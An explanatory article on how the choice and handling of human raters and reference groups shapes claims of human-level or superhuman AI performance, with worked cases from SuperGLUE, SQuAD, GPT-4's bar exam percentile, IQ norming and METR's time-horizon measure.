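# How variation among human raters undermines claims of human-level or superhuman AI performance

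## What a claim of human-level performance is made of

To claim human-level performance is to claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does a task as well as people do, and to claim superhuman performance is to claim that it does the task better. Most such claims rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The system and some people take the test, and whoever makes the claim compares their results. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "human-level" from "human-like". A human-level system matches or exceeds people's accuracy, while a human-like one also makes similar mistakes and is unsure about the same things. Headlines about AI overtaking people usually concern accuracy.

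People differ in what they know, how hard they try and how they interpret ambiguous questions, so the same system can score above some of them and below others. Before anyone can claim that "the AI scores above humans", someone has to reduce their scores to a single figure, called the human baseline.

### The parts of the claim

A claim such as "the AI scores above humans on reading comprehension" has six parts. The first two are the items, which are the individual questions, and the answer key, which is the set of answers the evaluation counts as correct. The next two are the people who took the test and the statistic, perhaps an average, that summarizes their results as the human baseline. The fifth is the testing conditions, which include the instructions, the time allowed, the pay and the tools on each side. The last is the comparison between the two scores, including the conclusion about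 ability drawn from it.

Researchers make choices at each of these points and do not always report them. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) examined the studies behind reports that language systems had overtaken people. Some studies did not give the number of people tested, some did not explain how the researchers had recruited them, and several gave no measure of how much the people differed from one another. A claim about image classification rested on results from one person.

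Recent proposals try to define the parts of such a claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state how many people took part and to justify any human statistic other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing people and AI systems with the same instructions, response format and access to tools.

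Even a carefully measured score may not show that a system has the ability a benchmark is named after. In *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) responds to the 2024 *Nature* headline quoted in her title, objecting that a benchmark's name describes only what its makers hope it tests. A system can outscore people on a "reading comprehension" test and still read less well than they do, for instance if the questions were in its training data or if it has learnt a shortcut that works on them.

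### Test takers, annotators and judges

A rater is any person whose answers or judgements are used in an evaluation. Raters can be test takers, annotators or judges, and a school history exam involves all three. The pupils who sit the exam are test takers. Several teachers decide beforehand which answers to the short questions will count as correct, and they are annotators because their labels make up the answer key. The essays have no answer key, so an examiner marks them as a judge.

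Suppose a chatbot sits the same examination and scores above the class average. The class may have been weak. The teachers may have made a mistake in the answer key that the chatbot also makes, so that a pupil who answered correctly lost the mark. Or the examiner may favour fluent prose. Testing a stronger class would fix only the first of these problems.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement measures how often raters give the same answer to the same item. The simplest version, percent agreement, is the share of items on which two raters match. Suppose two examiners, A and B, read the same 100 essays and mark each one pass or fail.

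| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| A fails | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 80 passes and 5 fails, so percent agreement is 85%. But both of them pass nearly everybody, and two people who pass nearly everybody will agree most of the time even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, here 0.85. P_e is the agreement expected by chance if both raters assigned passes and fails at their actual rates without looking at the essays. A passes 85% and B passes 90%, so by chance both pass an essay with probability 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, and both fail it with probability 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. P_e is therefore 0.78, and κ = 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the usual reading of kappa as the proportion of agreement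 left after chance agreement is removed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is. If the examiners had agreed on 45 passes and 40 fails, with the same 15 disagreements, percent agreement would still be 85%, but P_e would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.70. For this reason statisticians have no accepted threshold for a good kappa.

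Whether an AI appears to reach human level can depend on which of the two measures is used. If a program that passes every essay replaced examiner B, it would agree with A on the 85 essays that A passed. B agreed with A on the same number, so the program would reach human level by percent agreement, but its kappa would be 0.

### A worked case: SuperGLUE and SQuAD

Between 2018 and 2023, AI systems overtook the published human figures on SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two benchmarks of English-language understanding. Those systems have long been superseded, and their scores don't show what AI can do now. The case is useful for its method, because *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) traces each human figure to its source through the original papers.

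SuperGLUE was created because systems overtook the human score on an earlier benchmark, GLUE, within little more than a year. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, estimated that people score 87.1 on GLUE's nine tasks. They called this estimate conservative, and their test takers were non-experts who learnt each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced harder tasks, on which people averaged 89.8 and the paper's own best system averaged 71.5.

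Part of that gap came from how Wang and colleagues picked the tasks. They tested candidates on both people and BERT, a language model from 2018, and dropped several on which BERT already beat people or came close. On one test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, BERT scored 91.9% and people 84%. They warned that their human scores depended on how clear the instructions were and on the workers' engagement and ability. They had therefore used human scores to help choose the benchmark's tasks before anybody used those scores to judge a new system.

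By the time Declerck and colleagues wrote, humans had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. For each task, the table below gives the best score among the five leading systems, the human score, and how researchers obtained the human score. AX-g and AX-b are diagnostic sets that accompany the eight main tasks. A dash marks a detail that Declerck and colleagues do not give.

| Task | Best system | People | Items people answered | Human answers combined by | Pay per hour |
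|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 92.4 | 89.0 | 100 of 3,245 | majority of five | $23.75 |
| CB | 98.6 | 95.8 | 100 of 250 | majority of five | $23.75 |
| MultiRC | 89.6 | 81.8 | 166 of 166 | majority of four | – |
| ReCoRD | 96.4 | 91.7 | 10,000 of 10,000 | – | $3.60 |
| RTE | 96.0 | 93.6 | 500 of 3,000 | majority of five | $17.00 |
| AX-g | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100 of 356 | majority of five | $23.75 |
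| COPA | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100 of 500 | majority of five | $23.75 |
| WiC | 77.7 | 80.0 | 300 of 1,400 | average of four people | – |
| WSC | 98.6 | 100.0 | 146 of 146 | majority of five | $23.75 |
| AX-b | 72.9 | 76.6 | 100 of 1,104 | majority of five | $23.75 |

Systems lead on the first six rows, but the lead on AX-g is meaningless. AX-g checks for gender bias, and the human 99.3 is a "gender parity score", the percentage of sentence pairs, identical except for the gender of a pronoun, on which the answer stays the same. As Wang and colleagues themselves had pointed out, anyone who gives the same answer to everything scores 100.

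The other five leads are more serious, and no single weakness applies to all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered 100 items and the systems answered all 3,245. A random sample of 100 gives an imprecise human score, though not one biased against people. Four more correct answers would have raised that score from 89 to 93, above the best system's. The leads on CB and RTE, two tests of whether one statement follows from another, are even narrower, at 2.8 and 2.4 points. The RTE lead amounts to 12 items out of 500.

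The lead is widest on MultiRC, at 7.8 points. Sample size cannot explain it, because Declerck and colleagues count both the humans and the systems as having answered the whole test set, though Wang and colleagues marked the human figure as coming from a subset. MultiRC asks which of several candidate answers to a question are true, and its answer key is suspect. For one question about motion, it marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A system may learn such quirks from training examples, but a person who reads for meaning cannot guess them.

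ReCoRD has by far the largest human sample, with 2,257 workers and 10,000 items, and the lowest known pay, at $3.60 an hour. Declerck and colleagues reasonably suspect that the low pay kept workers from trying their hardest. But nobody repeated the test at a higher rate, and systems also beat the workers on BoolQ and CB, who earned $23.75 an hour.

The human column also mixes two kinds of score. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the researchers averaged the scores of four people, which ranged from 79 to 82. For most other tasks they took a majority vote, the answer that most raters gave to an item, which usually scores higher than a typical rater. The overall human score of 89.8 averages both kinds, so it isn't the score of a typical person or of a majority vote.

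Declerck and colleagues present the set-up as unfair to people, and they have a reasonable argument about pay and answer keys. But majority voting raises the human figure, and so does the screening that Wang and colleagues used for the tasks they measured themselves. Only workers who scored at or above the median in a training round could go on to the main test.

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, shows how the meaning of "human performance" can change within one benchmark. Test takers answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by highlighting a stretch of the text. For the original release, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected at least three answers to each test question from crowd workers paid $9 an hour. They treated the second answer as the human's attempt and the rest as the key, so the same pool of workers supplied both the test takers and the annotators. A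 system could match any of the answers, including the second, which gave it one more possible match than the human had.

Most of the points people lost this way had little to do with reading. If one worker's answer, "monsoon trough", is scored against another's, "movement of the monsoon trough", it gets zero on exact match, the stricter of SQuAD's two measures. The other measure, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. After the scoring rule drops "the", both words of the short answer appear in the long one (precision 1) and make up half of its four words (recall 0.5), so F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67.

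In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) used a new method to measure human performance on SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. They paid people $10.50 an hour, collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority vote. They noted that the earlier figure, based on a single human's answers, probably underestimated human performance. Human exact match was 82.3% on version 1.1 and 86.9% on version 2.0, although the newer questions were meant to be harder. The best systems later beat the human score by 8.3 points on version 1.1 and 4.1 points on version 2.0. The new method favoured people, but it can't explain all of the difference between those leads because the two versions also have different questions.

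Others left out most of this detail when they reported the results. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the first scores above the human F1 figures to September 2018 for version 1.1 and March 2019 for version 2.0. It describes the human benchmark as coming from a group of people who answered multiple-choice questions. SQuAD has no multiple-choice questions, and the human figure for version 1.1 came from scoring one worker's answer at a time.

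Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that the language models of their day had superhuman abilities. They also wrote that nobody could claim people were still better than the systems without results from a properly matched test.

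## How psychological testing defines a reference group

The human scores for SuperGLUE and SQuAD came from whichever crowd workers took the job. Makers of psychological tests, by contrast, first choose a population to compare test takers with, and then recruit people to represent it. That population is the reference group, and the recruited people's scores are the norms.

A raw score, such as 31 correct answers, means little without norms. In the United States, the main professional rules on norms are in *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by associations of educational researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME). The course notes *Norms and Standardized Scores* quote the two most relevant rules. Standard 5.8 requires norms to be based on a clearly described population that includes the people with whom test users will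 ordinarily want to compare their own test takers. Standard 5.9 requires test makers to report how they drew the sample, the participation rate, the testing dates and how precise the norms are. Some of the AI studies that Cowley and colleagues examined did not explain how the researchers recruited people, so they would not meet Standard 5.9.

### From a raw score to a rank

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is among the most widely used IQ tests, and its fifth edition, the WAIS-5, came out in August 2024. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes its norming sample. Between February 2023 and January 2024 the publisher, Pearson, tested 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each older band. Pearson stratified the sample, dividing the population into groups by age, sex, ethnicity, education and region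 and recruiting a set number from each. Its proportions closely matched the 2022 US census.

Still, Pearson excluded people with intellectual disabilities, psychiatric disorders or neurological conditions from the sample, as Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) note in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*. Many of the excluded people would probably have scored low, so a test taker ranks slightly lower against these norms than against the whole adult population.

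There are two common ways to express a score relative to the norms. The first is the percentile rank, the share of the reference group that scores below a given score. Because several people often get the same score, test makers usually count half of the ties as below:

PR = 100 × (B + T/2) / n

A score's percentile rank is 100 × (B + T/2) / n, where B is the number of people who scored lower, T is the number who got exactly that score, and n is the size of the group. In an example from *Norms and Standardized Scores*, 35 of 52 people scored below 31 and three scored 31, so the percentile rank of 31 is 100 × (35 + 1.5) / 52, or about 70.

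The second is the standard score, which measures distance from the group's average:

z = (X − M) / SD

X is the raw score, M is the group's mean, and SD is the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. An IQ is a standard score with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so IQ = 100 + 15z. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, an IQ of 115 is at the 84th percentile and 130 is at the 98th.

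Percentile ranks exaggerate small score differences in the middle of the curve, where most people are. Going from an IQ of 100 to 105 moves a person up 13 percentile points, while going from 130 to 135 adds little more than one.

### The same score in two reference groups

An IQ score normally compares a person with others of about the same age. For research on ageing, Winter, Dale and colleagues instead scored every age group against the norms for people aged 25 to 34. People aged 85 to 90 then had an average IQ of 77.8. The z-score is (77.8 − 100) / 15, or −1.48, which is at about the 7th percentile of the younger group. The same answers would put a person aged 85 to 90 at about the 50th percentile of their own age group.

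How much the reference group matters depends on the skill. Scored against young adults, the oldest group averaged 91.7 on verbal comprehension, at about the 29th percentile, but only 73.2 on processing speed, at about the 4th. Ageing does not explain the whole difference, since the two groups grew up in different times. The oldest group also had less schooling, though adjusting for this raised its average IQ only from 77.8 to 79.3.

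Both ranks are correct. A doctor who wants to know whether an 87-year-old's memory is unusually poor needs the older group, and someone who wants to know how fast the same person would work beside 30-year-olds needs the younger one. An AI system that gave the same answers as the average 87-year-old would have an IQ of 100 on the older group's norms and 78 on the younger group's, and it has no age to determine which norms apply.

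### How norms go out of date

Average performance on IQ tests rose in many countries over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The usual estimate for the United States is 3 IQ points per decade. Older norms are therefore easier to beat, and a person who takes an old test gets an inflated IQ. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends subtracting 0.3 points from the score for every year since the publisher collected the norms.

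The rise in IQ scores may have slowed. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman report a study in which 186 people took both the WAIS-5 and its predecessor, the WAIS-IV, whose norms date from 2007 and 2008. They averaged 101.6 on the old test and 99.7 on the new one, a difference equal to 1.2 points per decade. A second study, of 98 sixteen-year-olds, found the same rate. Both samples were small. The WAIS-5 also calculates IQ from seven subtests, while the WAIS-IV used ten, so some of the apparent slowdown may come from the change of test.

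The correction can decide whether a court may sentence someone to death, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disabilities. Winter and colleagues describe a prisoner, whom they call Jerome D., who scored 80 on the WAIS-IV when its norms were 16.5 years old. His state required an adjusted IQ of 75 or lower for a diagnosis. The standard correction subtracted 5 points, which lowered his score to 75. A correction of 1.2 points per decade would have subtracted only 2, and his adjusted score of 78 would have been too high for the diagnosis.

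Old norms were also part of a dispute about American schools in the 1980s. John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, noticed that his state's third-graders (aged eight or nine) ranked at the 65th percentile on a national test, although the state did badly on most other measures of education. In *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools* (Cannell, 1987), he surveyed all 50 states and found none below the national norm at elementary level. Of the 3,503 school districts for which he had results, 82% were above the norm. He estimated the true figure at over 90%, assuming that the wealthier states missing from his data would do better.

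In principle, every current pupil could be "above average" because the tests compared pupils with a norm group from years earlier. Test publishers said that achievement had risen since then. Education Week (1988) reported that one publisher, CTB, compared pupils tested in 1987 with its 1981 sample, found gains, and concluded that the 50th percentile had become harder to reach.

Cannell thought the norms had been too easy from the start. Arkansas and Oklahoma, two low-ranking states, scored around the 60th percentile on one test in its first year of use, a year after the publisher had normed it. The norm group had not practised for the test and included special-education pupils, whom schools often left out of later testing. He also accused schools of teaching the test questions. When Washington, D.C. replaced a seventeen-year-old test with a newer one in 1986, its elementary scores fell by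 20 percentile points. The drop fits his account, but newer norms alone would also have lowered the scores if achievement had risen.

Later evidence partly supported Cannell. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* reports that Linn, Graue and Sanders judged the gains of the late 1980s partly spurious in 1990, because the separate National Assessment of Educational Progress did not confirm them. The researchers then gave third-graders in one district other tests and found that their results on the district's high-stakes test did not carry over well. AI benchmarks have the same weakness when a system has trained on the questions and the people it is compared with have never seen them.

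Annual renorming would keep the comparison current, but it would hide progress. Rothman (1987), in *Normed Tests Skewed To Find Most Pupils 'Above Average'*, quotes Chester Finn of the US Education Department, who compared the practice to redefining the pound every time you gain weight. AERA, APA and NCME take a middle position, saying that test makers may need new norms after achievement has risen or fallen, or when different people start taking the test, even if the questions are still relevant.

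### How panels set a pass mark

A licensing exam instead tests whether a candidate is good enough to practice. A patient needs a competent surgeon, not necessarily one who is better than most other candidates. A panel of experts usually decides what score is good enough.

The best-known procedure for setting a pass mark is named after the American psychometrician William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Each panellist imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a panellist's estimates is the score they would expect this candidate to get, and the average of these sums across the panel becomes the pass mark.

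Panellists may picture different borderline candidates. Suppose five of them rate a 100-question exam and their totals are 58, 62, 65, 70 and 75. The average is 66, but it would be about 64 without the strictest panellist and 68 without the most lenient. If candidates' scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, about 73% pass at 64 and 58% at 68. Leaving out one of these panellists rather than the other can therefore change the result for about one candidate in seven.

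Organizers often show panellists how real candidates performed, let them discuss their estimates and then ask them to estimate again. The estimates tend to converge, but this may be because panellists defer to a confident colleague. The *Standards* require test makers to document how they set a pass mark and, where feasible, to check it against evidence of how people with different scores actually perform.

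Pass marks also differ between places that use the same exam. Most US states that use the Uniform Bar Examination, a test for future lawyers, pass candidates at 270 out of 400, while Arizona required 273 in 2023. When someone compares an AI with "people who passed", the reference group therefore depends partly on the pass mark an examining authority chose.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The figure spread widely and was then disputed. GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the dispute is still the best-documented case of a percentile that changed with the reference group.

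The Uniform Bar Examination has two halves, one of 200 multiple-choice questions and one of essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4's reported score was 298 (157 or 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the written half, with rounding). In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted that score and looked for the source of the percentile OpenAI had reported. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain its figure in its technical report. The most likely source was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the simulated exam. They had used a percentile chart from a recent sitting and found that the score approached the 90th percentile.

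A chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam fits this description, with a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score, converted to the Uniform scale, was about 264 in the February chart and 282 in the July chart.

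Martínez then compared the same score with other groups:

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from published Illinois charts. The other two are estimates because no official distribution exists for those groups. Martínez started from the official average of first-time takers on the multiple-choice half, 143.8, and assumed the same average for the written half. He inferred the spread of total scores from New York's pass rate and assumed a normal curve.

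The last row can be calculated from the third. On his curve, 31% of first-time takers score below 270 and fail, and 62% score below GPT-4. The share of passing candidates who score below GPT-4 is therefore (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%. The abstract of his paper gives 48%, which is the result for a score of 300. With Arizona's pass mark of 273, the same curve would put GPT-4 at about the 42nd percentile of passing candidates.

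The 15th percentile for writing is the weakest of these estimates. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with a written score below 135, as if they had all failed. Some of them would have passed because of their multiple-choice answers, and GPT-4 outscored them in writing. He acknowledged that the assumption was implausible but expected the errors to even out across the two halves of the exam.

He also checked the score by rerunning the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, almost exactly the original 75.7%. The instructions given to the model affected the score more. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and worked examples. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. This 23-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap between GPT-4's percentile among July takers and its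 percentile among people who passed, so a precise rank requires a fixed way of prompting as well as a fixed reference group.

The written score was harder to confirm. The original graders were lawyers, but they reported no training in bar exam grading and no official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. At first, the graders also knew which essays were the model's, though independent lawyers later graded samples blind and gave equal or higher marks. Martínez calculated that if the true written score were only 9 points lower, GPT-4's writing would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers.

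The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their main claim was a different one, that GPT-4 passed, and it holds up well. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported that the score was above even Arizona's threshold. Martínez agreed that the written score would have to be extremely inaccurate to erase a 28-point margin.

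The right percentile depends on the claim. In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argues for using first-time takers as the reference group, or those who passed if the figure is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. He acknowledges in the paper that the results of those who passed may not show the best they could do, because candidates gain almost nothing from scoring above the pass mark. February takers are a real group too, but hardly anyone who read "top 10% of test takers" would have pictured people who had mostly failed the exam before.

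### AI on an IQ scale and on a ladder of expertise

A more ambitious attempt to rank AI against people, from 2026, converts results in mathematics competitions into IQ equivalents based on their rarity. Each year six young people represent the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad, out of a birth cohort of about 4.1 million. That is roughly 1 in 680,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 170 on the normal curve. A perfect score, which AI systems achieved in July 2026, is rarer and corresponds to 177.

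The perfect scores and the comparison with the contestants are real, but the IQ is invalid because it has no norming sample. Nobody gave the exam to 4.1 million people, and the method assumes that everyone who never entered would have done worse. If, for each team member, another 99 people could have done as well with the same training, the rarity would be about 1 in 6,800 and the IQ would be 154.

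Even a proper norming sample has too few people to support scores this high. The highest scorer among the WAIS-5's 2,020 people represents 1 person in 2,020, or an IQ of about 149. Within an age band of 180 people, the limit is about 138. Scores above these limits depend on the assumed shape of the score distribution. An IQ on the WAIS-5 also combines seven subtests, whereas the olympiad tests only mathematics. People who are strong in one mental skill are usually strong in others, but AI systems can be excellent at one task and poor at another that most people find easier.

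The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab made a more careful attempt in 2026, when it published a ladder of human expertise. The ladder builds on a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that uses many benchmarks to place AI models and tasks on one scale of capability and difficulty. The Lab used human scores from earlier studies to add groups of people to the scale as if they were models. The table shows each rung, its position and the technical and scientific results behind it.

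| Rung | Position | Human results behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Average Human | 0.55 | Crowd workers on exam questions (MMLU, 34.5%) and school science (ScienceQA, 88.4%); a human score on trivia (TriviaQA, 79.7%) |
| Skilled Generalist | 1.54 | PhD-level scientists outside their field (GPQA Diamond, 21.9%); qualified annotators on school mathematics (GSM8K, 96.8%); one computer science PhD student on competition mathematics (MATH, 40%); students on computer tasks (OSWorld, 72.4%) |
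| Domain Expert | 2.54 | Two groups of PhD-level scientists in their own field (GPQA Diamond, 81.2% and 69.7%); an estimate for MMLU (89.8%) |
| Committee of Domain Experts | 2.97 | Combined answers of several teams on advanced mathematics (FrontierMath, 35%); agreement between finance experts (PRBench, 79.6%) |
| Top Performer | 4.53 | One top player on locating photographs (GeoBench, 90%); one three-time olympiad gold medallist on MATH (90%) |

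AI models passed the Average Human on this scale in late 2022, the Skilled Generalist in early 2024 and the Domain Expert in 2025. The strongest model in the data was GPT-5, at 2.81, but newer models have overtaken it.

The samples behind the rungs are very small. The Domain Expert rung has measured human scores from only one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, and the two expert groups on it differ by 11.5 points. The MMLU figure is an estimate by that benchmark's makers. One of the committee's two figures measures how often experts agreed with each other, not how they scored on a test. The Top Performer rung consists of two people with unrelated talents. The Lab nevertheless forecast that AI would reach this rung by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028, which is narrow for a target based on two people.

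The ranking of the human groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The Lab removed 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense, because people find them easy and AI has historically done poorly on them. With all 38 included, the Average Human ranked above both the Skilled Generalist and the Domain Expert. Ordinary people had scored well on tasks that the scale rates as difficult because AI does poorly on them, and nobody had tested these people on the hardest science questions. When the Lab estimated some of the missing scores, most expert groups moved back above the Average Human, but the Average Human still ranked too high.

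The Lab acknowledges most of this, including that most groups have only two to four data points and that its benchmarks are simplified substitutes for professional work. It argues that a capability score of 2.54 means nothing to most readers, and that even rough human reference points give them some idea of what the score represents. When a commenter objected that domain experts obviously still had jobs, the Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests and scored lower than the leading models.

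That reply is sound for GPQA Diamond, where scientists answered the questions and a model can beat their score. It does not justify the name "Domain Expert", which readers will take to include lawyers, engineers and doctors whom nobody tested. A rough scale is useful for tracking whether models are improving, and it would still be useful if the Lab named each rung after the people tested, as in "Above PhD-level scientists on GPQA Diamond".

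## Which people are tested, and under what conditions

Even a label like "PhD-level scientists on GPQA Diamond" leaves out how long the scientists had, how much they were paid and what they could look up, all of which can change a human baseline. Familiarity with the task can also change it, and is different from general skill. For example, an excellent programmer still works slowly in code that somebody else wrote.

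The time limit alone can determine whether humans or AI systems score higher on a test. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to complete tasks on their own, on seven machine-learning research problems. When both sides had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Agents have improved enormously since then, so these results are weak evidence of who would score higher today.

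The most closely examined case comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR measures AI by how long people take to do the same tasks, so the AI's score depends on which people are timed.

### How METR's time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a person needs, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

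METR first collected 170 tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. A later version of the suite has 228 tasks.

METR timed its own staff on the tasks that take under a minute. For the longer ones it timed contractors, professionals with an average of about five years' experience, who worked on the same platform as the AI while METR recorded their screens. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 150 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 150, or about 65 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 80.

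The AI then attempted each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, the AI would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

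The formula depends only on the ratio of t to h. If everyone tested had taken twice as long, every task length would double and so would every AI's horizon, even though the AIs had not changed.

By this measure AI has advanced very quickly. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon at 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025, with horizons doubling about every seven months. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon covers work that a computer can mark. On more open-ended tasks in METR's update, such as scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *Media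 Monitor* (2026).

### Contractors and maintainers

METR's contractors were skilled, but they were new to the code in front of them. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues took a handful of real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. They compared the contractors with the maintainers, the staff who look after that code. Four of the problems have times for both groups:

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's time relative to maintainer's | Contractor's fix |
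|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 times | usable as it was |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 times | needed changes first |
| Issue 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 14 times | usable as it was |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 times | usable, with small flaws |

The lowest ratio, for Issue 8, comes from a contractor whose fix was not yet good enough to use, so finishing it would have taken even longer. Contractors often did not know the tools. Their questions included "what is DVC?" (DVC is a program the repository relied on).

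Kwa and colleagues also gave the problems to three AI models of the time. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. Issue 11 involved adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer finished it in less than five minutes, but the models did not complete it in any of 30 runs.

OpenAI's o1, one of the three, had a horizon of 39 minutes. Dividing by the ratios in the table gives about 2 to 7 minutes of a maintainer's time. Four problems from one repository are too few to establish the conversion rate, but they show that "39 minutes of human work" means little without specifying who does the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It adds that METR's task lengths probably overestimate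 the time an expert would need.

Some of the extra time is not spent on the work itself. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer.

### Pay, failed attempts and averages

METR paid its contractors bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than others. This gave them a reason to guess quickly or abandon a hard task, because they could expect to earn more on the next one. Of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, only 286 succeeded.

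METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long tasks take. Kwa and colleagues say that measuring how each task's success rate rises with time would cost too much, and that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or missing expertise. They acknowledge that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter, especially long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

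If a fourth person had tried the task that took the others 30, 60 and 150 minutes, and had given up after 200, METR's method would still rate it at 65 minutes. But this person would have needed more than 200 minutes to finish, so the geometric mean for all four would be at least 86. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account across METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the AI horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

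The choice of average has a smaller effect. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimated that using the arithmetic mean would raise average times by about 25%. He also wrote that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, which would shorten the horizons. METR's choices therefore favour the AI in some ways and people in others, since inexperience with the code lengthens the horizons and leaving out failures shortens them.

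Some task lengths do not come from timed attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task, and that METR used an expert's value for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid times for them. A person who wrote one of these tasks describes the problem in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. No contractor completed the task under METR's timed conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor trusts the tester's honesty, but points out that METR's data list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one.

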